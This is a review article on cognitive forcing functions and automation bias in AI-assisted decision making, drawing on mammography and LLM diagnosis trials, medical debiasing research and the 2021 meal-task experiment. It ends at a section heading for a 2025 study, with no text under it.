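# Cognitive forcing functions in AI-assisted decision making

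## What a cognitive forcing function is and what problem it addresses

A cognitive forcing function is a feature of an interface or procedure that requires or prompts a person to reason at the moment of decision, before accepting an answer. The idea comes from medicine, where doctors used it to guard against diagnostic errors before they had AI advice. Designers of AI decision tools have since adapted it to a narrower problem: people often accept an AI system's wrong suggestions, including when they would have done better alone.

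A radiologist is reading a screening mammogram. Beside the image, the software suggests a BI-RADS category, the standard code for classifying breast findings, which guides the next step in the patient's care. The suggested category is too high for what the image shows, but the radiologist does not know this. Her own impression may be only half formed, and the software has been right on every case so far that morning. She can accept the suggestion in a second, but to enter a different category she has to trust her own reading over the software's and probably look at the image again.

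### Following and rejecting advice

Her choice has two possible outcomes, and a correct suggestion would have had two more.

| | The person follows the advice | The person rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **The advice is right** | Correct reliance on the AI | Underreliance, if the person's own answer is wrong |
| **The advice is wrong** | Overreliance | Correct rejection, though the person's own answer may also be wrong |

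Overreliance means following AI advice when it is wrong. Underreliance means rejecting AI advice when it is right and one's own answer is wrong. The second condition matters in tasks with more than one acceptable answer. Appropriate reliance means relying on the AI when it is right and on oneself when it is not. These terms describe behaviour, so *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) separates them from trust, which is an attitude. A person may have to use a system they distrust, or may highly trust one whose advice they have never assessed.

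The table also shows why the overall rate at which people follow advice is not very informative. Suppose a system gives 100 suggestions, 80 right and 20 wrong, and a user who used to accept them all starts ignoring a quarter of them at random. On average, she now rejects five wrong suggestions and 20 right ones. Her overreliance has fallen by a quarter, but she is no better at telling good advice from bad, an ability called reliance discrimination in this report. Researchers have several formal measures of it. A design that reduces overreliance may improve discrimination or only make people follow less advice.

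Much overreliance comes from automation bias, the tendency to accept automated recommendations and discount evidence against them. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (van Zyl, 2026) divides the resulting errors into commission errors, in which a clinician follows wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it, and omission errors, in which the clinician fails to act because the AI gave no prompt. Omission errors fit the table only if the absence of a prompt counts as advice. In practice it should, because when a screening tool marks nothing on a mammogram, the result is in effect advice that there is nothing to find.

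### How much wrong advice costs

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues put 27 radiologists in roughly the position described above. Each read 50 mammograms with suggestions from a simulation they believed was a real AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the rest. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

The very experienced radiologists chose the correct category for 82.3% of the mammograms when the AI's suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. Accuracy fell from 81.3% to 24.8% among moderately experienced readers and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers. The very experienced group had only five people, with more than 15 years of experience on average, according to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

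When the AI's suggestions are correct, the three groups are within three percentage points of each other in accuracy. Experience makes a noticeable difference only when the suggestions are wrong. A hospital that tested its readers mostly on cases the AI got right would therefore learn very little about which of them could catch a mistake.

It is unclear how far these figures apply to a working clinic. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, points out that twelve errors in 40 is far above the error rate of systems in clinical use, and that the readings did not affect any patients. These differences could bias the result in either direction. Frequent errors might make readers more suspicious than they would be in practice, so the experiment would understate the problem, but readers might also take less care when no patient is at stake, which would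 overstate it. The study's comparison is also between correct and incorrect suggestions rather than between reading with and without AI, so part of the gap comes from the help that correct suggestions gave. And because BI-RADS has several categories, a reader could reject an incorrect suggestion and still choose another wrong category, so not every error in the study was overreliance.

In a July 2026 study, Yan Chen of the University of Nottingham and her team compared mammogram reading with and without AI. Ten readers interpreted mammograms first unaided and then, six weeks later, with a commercially available tool. The final analysis covered 60 cases. On the cancers that the tool had missed, median sensitivity (the share of cancers that a reader catches) fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*.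 The additional misses are omission errors. On healthy cases that the tool had flagged by mistake, specificity (the share of healthy cases that a reader correctly clears) rose from 21% to 39%. The readers seem to have become less inclined to call something suspicious in both sets of cases. The study is small, and the researchers deliberately packed the test set with AI errors, but it suggests that a missing prompt can mislead readers as badly as a wrong one.

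Both studies concern AI suggestions about images, given as a category or a mark. Language models offer diagnoses in fluent prose, and doctors can consult them about almost any case. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial that ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate a model's output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers inserted deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

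Reviewers who did not know which group each physician was in scored the diagnostic reasoning. The group with error-free advice averaged 84.9% and the group with flawed advice 73.3%, a difference of 14.0 percentage points after statistical adjustment (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second. These averages appear to include the three cases without planted errors. If both groups did equally well on those, the difference on the other three was about twice the overall 14-point difference.

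Consultation was voluntary, and about 70% of the participants chose it, according to NEJM Clinician. The participants had also received the kind of training that people often propose as a remedy. Sánchez rightly warns that the trial does not prove training is useless, since it included no untrained physicians and so cannot show whether the course reduced the damage. It does show that the damage was still substantial after 20 hours of training.

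Sánchez describes an experiment in which physicians received the same incorrect advice, labeled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount under both labels. This makes it doubtful that people follow wrong AI advice mainly because they are in special awe of machines. Part of the problem may be how people take any advice when they are unsure.

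Underreliance is also a problem, though its effects are harder to establish. In an earlier trial by Goh and colleagues, which Sánchez also reviews, 50 physicians worked through complex cases with or without access to GPT-4. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Goh and colleagues suggest that some physicians dismissed correct advice that contradicted their first impression, but poor prompting could also explain why access helped so little, and the trial tested neither explanation. The result is still a reason for caution about reducing overreliance by making people more sceptical of all AI advice.

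### Why designers looked beyond explanations

Most designers' first remedy was to explain the suggestion, for example by showing the features that counted most towards it. The idea was that users who could see the reasoning should be able to spot when it had gone wrong.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, argued that this expectation misjudges how people use such tools. People seldom make the effort to evaluate every explanation, and instead settle on a general rule about whether to follow the system. An explanation can then make the system seem competent, so that people accept more of its suggestions, whether right or wrong. Explanations did reduce overreliance in a later set of five studies with 731 participants, cited in *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, but only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the task oneself. In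 medicine, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, concludes that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations.

Warnings have a similar weakness. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for sonographers, describes work on chest X-rays in which clinicians followed incorrect AI advice even after hearing that the system was unreliable. Clinicians can't tell from a general warning which cases need extra care.

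More specific information can work better. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 AI-trained physicians evaluated six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw the model's general benchmark accuracy and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic-light colour, which the researchers derived from three other language models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the group without the extra cues (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The display seems to have helped even though it was not a forcing function, since it did not require the physicians to do anything. Unlike an ordinary explanation, it provided an outside opinion on each case. Its value presumably depends on how good that opinion is, and if the other models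 make the same mistake as the first, the light will be green for a wrong recommendation.

Information sometimes helps, but the evidence is mixed enough that Buçinca and colleagues shifted their focus from the content of the advice to how users receive it.

### The families of forcing function

A cognitive forcing function changes the steps a user takes to reach an answer by requiring them to do something before they see the advice, or after they see it but before they give a final answer. Explanations and warnings add information to the screen but leave those steps unchanged, so the radiologist can skip the explanation and accept the category with the same click as before.

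A cognitive forcing function also differs from a cognitive forcing strategy, which in medicine is a thinking routine that clinicians learn and apply to guard against a known error. A forcing function is built into the tool or the procedure, so it doesn't depend on the clinician remembering to use it, as a strategy does.

The designs fall into four families.

| Family | What the user must do | At which moment |
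|---|---|---|
| Withholding advice | Request the advice, give an answer first, or work out a missing part | Before the full advice appears |
| Delaying advice | Wait for a set time with the case in view | Between seeing the case and seeing the advice |
| Asking for reasons | State why the advice deserves acceptance or rejection, or rule out an alternative | Usually after the advice appears and before the answer is final |
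| Checklists | Go through a fixed set of points and confirm each | Usually just before the answer is final |

Forcing functions can withhold the AI's help to different degrees. Buçinca and colleagues built two versions for an experiment in which people looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. In the lighter version, the AI's suggestion and explanation stayed hidden until the participant clicked a button. The researchers hoped that people who had asked for an explanation would be more likely to read it. In the stricter version, participants made the whole decision unaided, then saw the AI's suggestion and could revise their answer. This version is meant to counter anchoring, the pull that a first piece of information exerts on later judgment. It also lets users compare the AI's answer with their own, and if the two differ, they may want to know why.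 A third version gives a partial explanation and leaves the user to work out the rest.

A delay resembles withholding, except that the advice appears automatically after a set time. In the same experiment, a third group saw a message that the AI was processing the image, and the suggestion appeared after 30 seconds. Buçinca and colleagues expected people to form their own hypothesis during the wait and then check the explanation against it.

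A design that asks for reasons typically does so when the advice is already on the screen, so it cannot prevent anchoring. It intervenes between reading the advice and adopting it. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), a study of AI-assisted writing, describes designs that have users consider alternatives, question the AI's recommendation or give grounds for accepting or rejecting it. The radiologist might have to name the feature in the image that supports the suggested category before the software lets her enter that category. If she cannot find one, she has a reason to doubt the suggestion.

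Checklists replace the open question with a fixed list of questions, such as whether she has compared the image with the previous one and whether she has looked at the areas the AI did not mark. The list can direct attention to errors its makers already know about, such as the omission errors in the study by Yan Chen's team, but it protects less against errors that nobody thought to include.

Designs in every family can enforce only an action. A user can click the button at once on every case, enter a throwaway first answer, ignore the case during a 30-second wait, type "looks right" or tick every box unread. The designs differ in how easy they make this and in how much time or effort it takes. Waiting requires no mental work, whereas an unaided first answer at least leaves a record that someone can compare with the final one.

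Designers often combine forcing functions with explanations. In the meal experiment, some participants had to click or wait to see the same explanation that others saw immediately. Any difference between the groups therefore came from how and when they received the advice.

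## Forcing strategies in medical diagnosis before AI

Emergency physicians make an unusually large number of decisions with limited time and resources. In *Achieving Quality in Clinical Decision Making* (2002), the Canadian emergency physician Pat Croskerry described how they cope partly by using heuristics, mental shortcuts that usually work but occasionally mislead. In *Cognitive forcing strategies in clinical decisionmaking* (2003), he proposed that clinicians learn metacognition, the practice of examining their own thinking, and use it to develop routines that interrupt predictable errors before they do harm.

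Three of the errors he and others had in mind come up repeatedly. They were the most frequent errors in *Immersive high fidelity simulation of critically ill patients to study cognitive errors*, a pilot study in which clinicians treated simulated patients. Anchoring was also associated with delays in reaching the correct diagnosis.

| Error | What goes wrong | A routine against it |
|---|---|---|
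| Premature closure | The clinician accepts a diagnosis before checking it properly | Review the list of possible diagnoses before admitting the patient |
| Anchoring | The clinician fixes on an early impression and adjusts too little as new findings arrive | Suppose the opposite is true and look for findings that would support it |
| Search satisficing | The clinician stops looking after finding one problem | After finding one fracture on an X-ray, look for a second |

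Some of these routines apply to almost any patient, while others guard against a specific diagnostic error. UMEM Educational Pearls, a series of teaching notes for emergency physicians, gives the example of mistaking a head injury for drunkenness. A physician who has learned a strategy for this error recognises the risk when a confused patient arrives smelling of alcohol, and checks for signs of a head injury before deciding whether alcohol explains the confusion.

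*Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* (Hartigan, Brooks and colleagues, 2020) describes the skills a physician needs to counter her own biases. She has to know the common biases, detect one in her own thinking, decide to intervene and apply the right strategy, all without becoming unable to decide. Detection is probably the hardest part, because biases work unnoticed. Motivation is also a problem. Croskerry (2013) pointed out that many of the obstacles to changing how clinicians think are themselves biases. An overconfident doctor, for instance, will see little need for a routine against overconfidence.

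### One case through a diagnostic time-out

A diagnostic time-out is a pause in which a clinician re-examines the working diagnosis before acting on it. It has no standard script, but Hartigan and colleagues describe a case that shows one way to do it.

A patient with obesity and poorly controlled diabetes has pain, warmth and redness in the left leg. The pattern fits cellulitis, a skin infection, and the physician is about to prescribe antibiotics. She stops, states the diagnosis and lists the evidence for it: the leg's appearance and the diabetes, which makes infections more likely.

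Next she asks herself what she has not yet found out. She has not asked about recent operations or read the medication list. When she does, she learns that the patient recently had surgery, has hardly moved since and takes oral contraceptives.

She then asks what else could make a leg look like this, and which possibility would be the most dangerous to miss. A deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot in the leg, can cause the same pain, warmth and redness, and part of the clot may break off and travel to the lungs. Surgery, immobility and oral contraceptives raise the risk of a clot. She now has two plausible diagnoses, so she orders an ultrasound scan to look for a clot before settling on either.

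The pause led the physician to return to the medication list, but she had to know already that contraceptives make clots more likely. A physician without that knowledge could follow every step carefully and still send the patient home with antibiotics.

A time-out that a physician learns in a course and must remember to take is a cognitive forcing strategy. It becomes a forcing function if the hospital's software blocks her from admitting the patient until she enters an alternative diagnosis. Researchers have tested both approaches, using rather different study designs.

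### Strategies taught in advance

Sherbino, Kulasegaram and colleagues (2014), in *Ineffectiveness of cognitive forcing strategies to reduce biases in diagnostic reasoning*, tested a typical course at McMaster University in Canada. In the first week of a four-week emergency medicine rotation, 145 final-year medical students attended a 90-minute seminar on search satisficing and availability bias, the tendency to favour a diagnosis because similar cases come easily to mind. They practised the forcing strategies on cases and received feedback. Another 46 students had 90 minutes for private study instead. More than three weeks later, both groups took an examination that included six test cases, each with an X-ray or an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity.

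Two cases had a second diagnosis to find, such as a dislocated finger joint in a hand that also had a broken bone. Of the trained students, 52% searched for a second diagnosis, compared with 48% of the untrained students. Among those who searched, 54% of the trained students and 48% of the untrained ones got it right. In two more cases, the correct diagnosis was an uncommon one rather than the common one, and 45% of each group identified it. None of these differences was statistically significant.

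The last two cases each had only one diagnosis. The researchers included them to see whether training would make students search too much. It did not, but 64% of the trained students and 77% of the untrained ones still reported a second diagnosis that did not exist. Students in both groups could not reliably tell which cases had a second diagnosis, since they were at least as likely to report one when it was absent as when it was present.

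The study does not rule out a modest benefit. Instead of randomising the students, the researchers trained the first eight rotations and left the next three untrained. The sample was large enough to detect a difference of about 20 percentage points, so the study could easily have missed a smaller one. On the single-diagnosis cases, 76.5% of the trained students named the correct diagnosis, compared with 55% of the others, which could be an unexpected benefit of the seminar or a sign that the groups differed from the start. The students may also have forgotten the seminar after three weeks, although an earlier pilot by the same group had found no effect immediately after training either.

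Jenkins and Youngstrom (2016) got very different results in *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Cognitive Debiasing Improves Assessment and Treatment Selection*. They recruited 137 mental health professionals in the United States. All watched a short online presentation about bipolar disorder in children, which clinicians both miss and overdiagnose. For 56 participants, the presentation also covered common reasoning errors and ways to avoid them. Each participant then assessed four written cases.

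The group with the extra training made an average of 1.5 errors in the four cases, and the control group made 3.0. One case described a depressed 14-year-old. Good practice with such a patient is to check for past episodes of mania, which 69% of the control group and 23% of the trained group failed to consider. For a seven-year-old with symptoms of both mania and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, the error rates were 59% in the control group and 29% in the trained group.

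These are large effects, but the training contained much more than advice to examine one's thinking. It included a mnemonic for the symptoms of mania, symptom checklists and a method for calculating the probability of the disorder. In one case, about 6% of children in a similar clinic would have bipolar disorder, which corresponds to odds of 0.06/0.94, or about 0.064. The child's family history multiplies the odds by 2.5 and a questionnaire score multiplies them by 2.3:

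0.064 × 2.5 × 2.3 ≈ 0.37

Odds of 0.37 correspond to a probability of 0.37/1.37, or 27%. The control group's average estimate was 46.4% and the trained group's was 34.2%. Learning this calculation gives clinicians a method for solving the problem as well as a warning about bias, and the trial cannot separate the effects of the two.

The trained group considered mania more often where others overlooked it and gave lower estimates where others guessed too high, so they did not just become more suspicious of everything. Participants assessed the cases straight after the presentation, so it is unclear whether the effect lasts.

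### Tools applied at the moment of decision

The McMaster result may have occurred because the students forgot the seminar or didn't recognise when to use it. A tool that appears with every case removes both problems.

In *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias*, O'Sullivan and Schofield (2019) reported a randomised trial of SLOW, an on-screen checklist. Doctors and medical students worked through ten cases, each designed to trigger a particular bias. After each case, the intervention group had to complete the checklist before continuing. Its questions covered how sure they were, what was lacking or needed linking, whether the opposite might be true and what the worst case would be.

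The SLOW group solved an average of 2.8 cases and the control group 3.1 (95% confidence interval for the difference −0.94 to 0.45). The researchers had hoped for one extra correct case in ten, and the interval excludes a benefit that large. Only 76 of the 300 recruits gave usable answers, which is the main reason for caution. Most of the others left after one or two questions, and some raced through with nonsense answers. Those who left may have included people the tool would have helped.

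The checklist did not slow people down much. The SLOW group took 113 seconds longer over ten cases, or about 11 seconds per case, a difference that could be due to chance. O'Sullivan and Schofield wondered whether participants had just clicked through the prompts.

Separate interviews with 20 students and doctors gave more favourable results. The researchers asked them to think aloud while solving the cases, and most used SLOW. They liked it, and many went back to the start of a case and reconsidered it. Some who kept a wrong diagnosis still made a safer plan for the patient, a benefit that the trial's count of correct answers would have missed. But thinking aloud also slows people down, so the interviews may have made the tool look more useful than it is when people work alone. The users' approval is therefore weak evidence that the tool made them more accurate.

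Checklists have a good reputation in medicine for reasons other than diagnosis. Hartigan and colleagues recount that a surgical safety checklist reduced complications and deaths in hospital. Surgical checklists mostly remind a team to carry out actions that everyone agrees are necessary, such as counting the instruments. A diagnostic checklist instead asks a person to reconsider a judgment, and ticking an item does not show that the person reasoned well.

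The wording of the checklist might also matter. Sibbald, Sherbino and colleagues (2019), in *Debiasing versus knowledge retrieval checklists to reduce diagnostic error in ECG interpretation*, compared two kinds. One had questions about the reader's thinking, such as whether a cognitive bias had affected their judgment. The other listed features of the ECG to examine: rate, rhythm, axis, hypertrophy, ischaemia and intervals. They randomly assigned 40 first-year residents (doctors in specialist training) and 21 more experienced trainees to one of the checklists or to a general instruction to check their work. Each participant interpreted 20 ECGs and could revise each answer after the check.

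The checklist groups made slightly fewer errors than the control group, but the difference could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.55). Experience made a much larger difference, with first-year residents making 1.52 errors per ECG and the experienced trainees 0.60.

Checklists about the content of the case did slightly better in earlier trials that Sibbald and colleagues review. In their own previous studies, a list of ECG features reduced errors slightly but consistently. In a 2013 trial by Shimizu and colleagues, a list of possible diagnoses reduced errors among medical students, while a list of biases did not. But the benefit was inconsistent, appearing only on easy cases in one group of students and only on difficult cases in another.

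Asking doctors to take more time has been no more effective. Hartigan and colleagues describe a study in which residents told to slow down spent longer on their cases but were no more accurate.

The medical trials therefore give little evidence that tools used at the moment of decision work better than training. None of them directly compared the two. The largest benefit came from the training that Jenkins and Youngstrom designed, and SLOW failed even though it appeared on every case. A built-in prompt may still solve the problem of forgetting, even if it cannot make people reconsider a diagnosis properly.

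### Structured reflection

Structured or guided reflection is more demanding and has done somewhat better. Clinicians form a first diagnosis, propose alternatives and look for evidence for and against each one before giving a final answer. It resembles a time-out with the steps written out.

Sibbald and colleagues report that Mamede and Schmidt's studies of reflection found small but fairly consistent reductions in errors. They also note that reflection takes a lot of effort, does not work when clinicians choose which cases to reconsider, and seems to help only when clinicians can go back to a written version of the case. The second drawback is a reason to have someone or something other than the clinician choose the cases.

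Whether reflection improves diagnosis seems to depend on experience. In an experiment by Mamede and colleagues, described in Hartigan's review, conscious deliberation made residents more accurate on complex cases but made medical students less accurate. Lambe, Hevey and Kelly (2018), in *Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students*, had 186 students diagnose fictional cases from first impressions or with a short or long version of guided reflection. Neither version improved their accuracy. Students may not yet have enough medical knowledge for reflection to help.

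Reflection does not always help residents either. The scoping review *Educational strategies in the health professions to mitigate cognitive and implicit bias* describes an experiment on dengue fever in which availability bias led residents to the wrong diagnosis and reflection did not reliably correct it.

*From Classroom to Clinic*, a 2025 review of orthopaedic education, describes a study that is especially similar to making decisions with AI advice. In the study, 79 third-year residents diagnosed written cases that came with a suggested diagnosis from the referring doctor, and some of these suggestions were misleading. Residents accepted 25.9% of the misleading suggestions when they did not reflect and 17.6% when they did. When the suggestion was correct, reflection raised their accuracy from 49.1% to 62.0%.

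After reflection, the residents made better use of correct suggestions and resisted more of the misleading ones. This suggests that they became better at telling the two apart, because greater scepticism alone should have led them to reject more of the correct suggestions too. This was a single study with written cases, but it shows that a forcing procedure can do more than reduce how often people follow advice.

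### Biased reasoning or missing knowledge

The uneven results bear on a long dispute about why doctors make diagnostic errors. Croskerry and others argue that many errors come from fast, intuitive thinking that goes wrong in predictable ways. If so, doctors often have the knowledge they need but fail to use it, and a well-timed prompt should help.

There is plenty of evidence that biases and diagnostic errors occur together, but its quality is poor. *Cognitive biases associated with medical decisions* (Saposnik, Redelmeier and colleagues, 2016) reviewed 20 studies with 6,810 physicians. Biases and related traits, such as low tolerance of risk, were associated with diagnostic inaccuracies in 36.5% to 77% of the case scenarios. The reviewers rated 12 of the studies as low quality and only one as high. In the three studies that looked at the most biases, reported rates of anchoring ranged from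 5.9% to 87.8%, which suggests that researchers were not all measuring the same thing.

Geoffrey Norman, a medical education researcher at McMaster and a co-author of the student trial, is the best-known critic of this view. In *Dual process models of clinical reasoning*, Norman, Pelaccia and colleagues argue that knowledge is central to diagnostic skill. Both fast recognition and slow analysis depend on it, so either can fail without it. In *Diagnostic Reasoning*, Monteiro and Norman (2013) add that neither making students aware of biases nor encouraging slower, more analytical thinking has reduced error rates, whereas strategies that help people apply relevant knowledge have had some success.

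Patient records give Norman's side some support. Sibbald and colleagues cite a chart review by Zwaan and colleagues, which found that insufficient knowledge was the main cause of substandard care for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Sherbino and colleagues point to another of their own findings, that doctors taking a licensing examination were less accurate on the cases where they took longer to reach a diagnosis. But people tend to take longer when they don't know the answer, so this result shows only that the extra thinking was often not enough, not that it was useless.

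The checklist trials should help settle the matter, since a list of biases should work if the problem is biased reasoning, and a list of medical content should work if it is a lack of knowledge. Shimizu's results somewhat favour the knowledge explanation, but neither list clearly helped in the ECG trial. That trial also gives some support to both sides. Experienced readers made far fewer errors, as Norman would expect. Readers also made more errors on ECGs that the researchers had paired with misleading information or that contained several problems, as Croskerry would expect. But an ECG with several problems gives a reader more to miss, so bias may not explain the whole difference.

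The SLOW trial is just as hard to interpret. O'Sullivan and Schofield designed their cases to need no advanced medical knowledge, and experienced doctors made the same errors as students, which suggests biased reasoning. But 98.6% of participants failed the case on base rates (how common a condition is, before any test results are considered). They probably failed because they had never learned how to handle such probabilities, which a reminder to consider the opposite would not teach them.

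The two explanations conflict less than the dispute suggests. The physician in the time-out case knew about contraceptives and clots but had not thought of them, so the pause could help her. A medical student who had never learned the connection would have needed a textbook, a colleague or a list of possible diagnoses. This would explain why reflection has helped residents more than students, and why the training that supplied facts and methods along with warnings had the largest effect. Prompts to think harder are useful mainly to people who could have found the answer without new information, and the trials have not yet established what share of real diagnostic errors such people make.

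Finding out would require studies of doctors at work, which are still scarce. Khan, Bradford and colleagues (2025), in *Two decades of diagnostic safety research*, note that research on how clinicians think has taken place mainly in experiments and simulations, and argue that anything that adds to clinicians' workload should be backed by strong evidence. The few exceptions that Hartigan and colleagues mention had mixed results. After a workshop on biases, family medicine residents who applied the lessons to their own patients were no better at recognising when they were at risk of bias. Hospital doctors who used a guided reflection tool to review patients' readmissions changed how they planned discharges, and readmissions within 30 days fell and stayed lower. This benefit came from reviewing past cases rather than from a prompt at the moment of diagnosis.

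## The 2021 experiment with AI advice and its successors

Buçinca and colleagues adapted cognitive forcing functions to AI advice, citing medical research as evidence that a prompt at the moment of decision improves diagnosis more than education does. The medical trials give that claim little support, so the case for using forcing functions with AI depends mainly on the group's 2021 experiment and the studies that followed it.

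The researchers ran the experiment online with 199 adults in the United States, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. Participants earned $2.50 for a session of about 15 minutes, and the top performer in each batch received a $3 bonus. The researchers chose a task about food because anyone can attempt it, whereas judges and clinicians are hard to recruit.

### The meal task

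Each question showed a picture of a meal in which one ingredient had far more carbohydrate than the others. Participants first chose which ingredient to remove, from a list of about ten. They then chose a replacement from a second list of about ten, looking for something low in carbohydrate but similar in flavour. Someone choosing at random would find the main carbohydrate source 10% of the time and get both choices right about 1% of the time.

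The AI was a simulation, which let the researchers control when it made mistakes. It listed the ingredients it had recognised on the plate and offered four replacements for the one highest in carbohydrate. For each replacement, it gave the estimated carbohydrate reduction and the similarity in flavour. The researchers calculated similarity from a database of flavour molecules. If A and B are the sets of molecules in two ingredients, then

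similarity = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

which is the number of molecules the two share, divided by the number found in either. They ranked the replacements by the harmonic mean of similarity and carbohydrate reduction, a kind of average that is high only when both figures are high. The correct second choice was the replacement at the top of this ranking.

The AI was right on 75% of the questions. On the rest, it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrate and suggested replacing the next largest source, which never contained much. For example, if a plate held rice, chicken and carrots, its ingredient list might omit the rice, and it would suggest replacing the carrots. A participant could catch this kind of mistake by comparing the list with the picture.

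Two designs showed the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately, and one of these also showed the AI's confidence as a percentage when the AI was uncertain. Three others were forcing functions: participants saw the advice only on request, after a 30-second wait, or after giving their own answer, which they could then update. In a sixth condition, participants had no AI. Buçinca and colleagues cite some earlier support for answering first, from a 2019 study by Green and Chen in which people made better decisions when they saw an AI's recommendation after deciding unaided.

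Each participant answered two blocks of questions, with a different design in each. Each block began with a practice question, after which the AI gave nine correct suggestions and three wrong ones. The researchers also ran three exploratory designs that they did not report. They excluded 49 recruits who had repeatedly chosen to remove ingredients that were not on the plate and had answered no questions correctly.

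### What forcing changed

The table gives the averages, after statistical adjustment for differences between participants.

| | No AI | Explanations | Forcing functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the main carbohydrate source, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice of source | n/a | 64% | 48% |
| Got both choices right, all questions | 17% | 35% | 33% |
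| Got both right when the AI was wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |
| Followed the AI's wrong advice on both choices | n/a | 30% | 26% |

On the questions that the AI got wrong, about half of the unaided participants found the carbohydrate source, compared with only 8% of those who saw the AI's suggestion and explanation. Many of those who answered wrongly after seeing the AI's advice presumably knew enough to answer correctly without it, so a prompt to think should help them most.

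Forcing did help them, raising the share who found the source from 8% with explanations to 27%. That recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to the AI's mistakes. Overreliance on the choice of source fell from 64% to 48%, while the share who chose some other wrong ingredient hardly changed, at 27% with explanations and 26% with forcing. So the participants who stopped following the AI mostly found the right answer, which suggests that they were looking at the plate and not just rejecting the suggestion.

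Buçinca and colleagues had also predicted that forcing would improve overall accuracy, but it did not. This implies that the forcing groups, which did better when the AI was wrong, did slightly worse when it was right. Both groups scored well below the 75% they would have achieved by accepting every suggestion.

The results for the full decision are weaker. Overreliance fell only from 30% to 26%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This may be partly because the second choice was a poor test. Participants had to match a ranking whose formula they did not know, and picking the second-best replacement for the rice earned no credit. Finding the source is probably a better measure of whether people noticed the AI's mistake, but users of such a tool also need a good replacement. Even with forcing, only 9% got both choices right when the AI was wrong.

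The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another on any measure. However, the paper's totals imply that about 44 people used each design with AI advice, and each person saw only three wrong suggestions while using it, so the experiment could have missed quite large differences. It shows that the three designs worked on average, but it gives no reason to prefer answering first over waiting or clicking, and one of the three might have had no effect.

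Buçinca and colleagues also suggest that some earlier studies may have overstated how useful explanations are to someone who is busy making a decision. Those studies asked people to predict an AI's output from its explanation. This task makes people pay attention to the explanation, which may itself be a strong form of cognitive forcing.

### Whether people disliked the forcing functions

After each block, participants rated four statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

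| | No AI | Explanations | Forcing functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| I trust this AI's suggestions | n/a | 3.91 | 3.72 |
| I would like to use this system frequently | 3.13 | 3.78 | 3.62 |
| I found this task difficult | 3.66 | 2.86 | 2.84 |
| The system was complex | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |

Participants' ratings of cognitive forcing and explanations differed significantly only on complexity. They found the task equally difficult with either and preferred both to having no AI.

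The paper's abstract nevertheless reports a trade-off in which people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most. The average ratings do not show this, and the individual forcing designs did not differ significantly from each other. The evidence for the trade-off is mostly correlational. Participants who trusted the AI more, or liked the system more, did worse when the AI was wrong. Those who found the task more difficult were better at finding the source on those questions.

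These correlations could have arisen without any trade-off between designs. Participants gave their ratings at the end of a block, so someone who had caught the AI recommending a replacement for the carrots had good reason to trust it less. People also differ in how readily they trust a system, whatever its interface. The experiment provides little evidence that effective forcing functions are unpopular, though they may well be, especially after weeks of use.

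### Who benefited in 2021

Buçinca and colleagues worried that cognitive forcing functions might mainly help people who already like to think hard. They used four questions to measure need for cognition, a stable trait describing how much a person enjoys and seeks effortful thinking, and split the participants at the median score.

| When the AI was wrong | High scorers, explanations | High scorers, forcing | Low scorers, explanations | Low scorers, forcing |
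|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found the carbohydrate source | 8% | 29% | 9% | 26% |
| Followed the AI's choice of source | 77% | 57% | 50% | 37% |
| Got both choices right | 2% | 11% | 3% | 6% |

The paper concludes that cognitive forcing benefited people with a high need for cognition more. Later work repeats this conclusion. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, for instance, does so without mentioning that low scorers gained almost as much on finding the source, from 9% to 26%, and that this gain was statistically significant. Low scorers' improvement on the full decision and their reduction in overreliance were not significant, but a result that is significant in one half of a sample and not in the other does not establish that the two halves differ.

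With explanations alone, high scorers, who enjoy effortful thinking, followed the AI's wrong choice of source 77% of the time, compared with 50% for low scorers. But low scorers made more mistakes of their own, so they were no more likely to find the right answer.

High scorers also rated the system lower with forcing than with explanations. Their average trust fell from 3.89 to 3.56, and their wish to use the system fell from 3.75 to 3.44. Low scorers' ratings did not change significantly. This difference seems odd, since high scorers are people who enjoy thinking. Perhaps they disliked not being able to choose when to think, or had noticed more of the AI's mistakes.

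### A comparison of six interfaces in 2025

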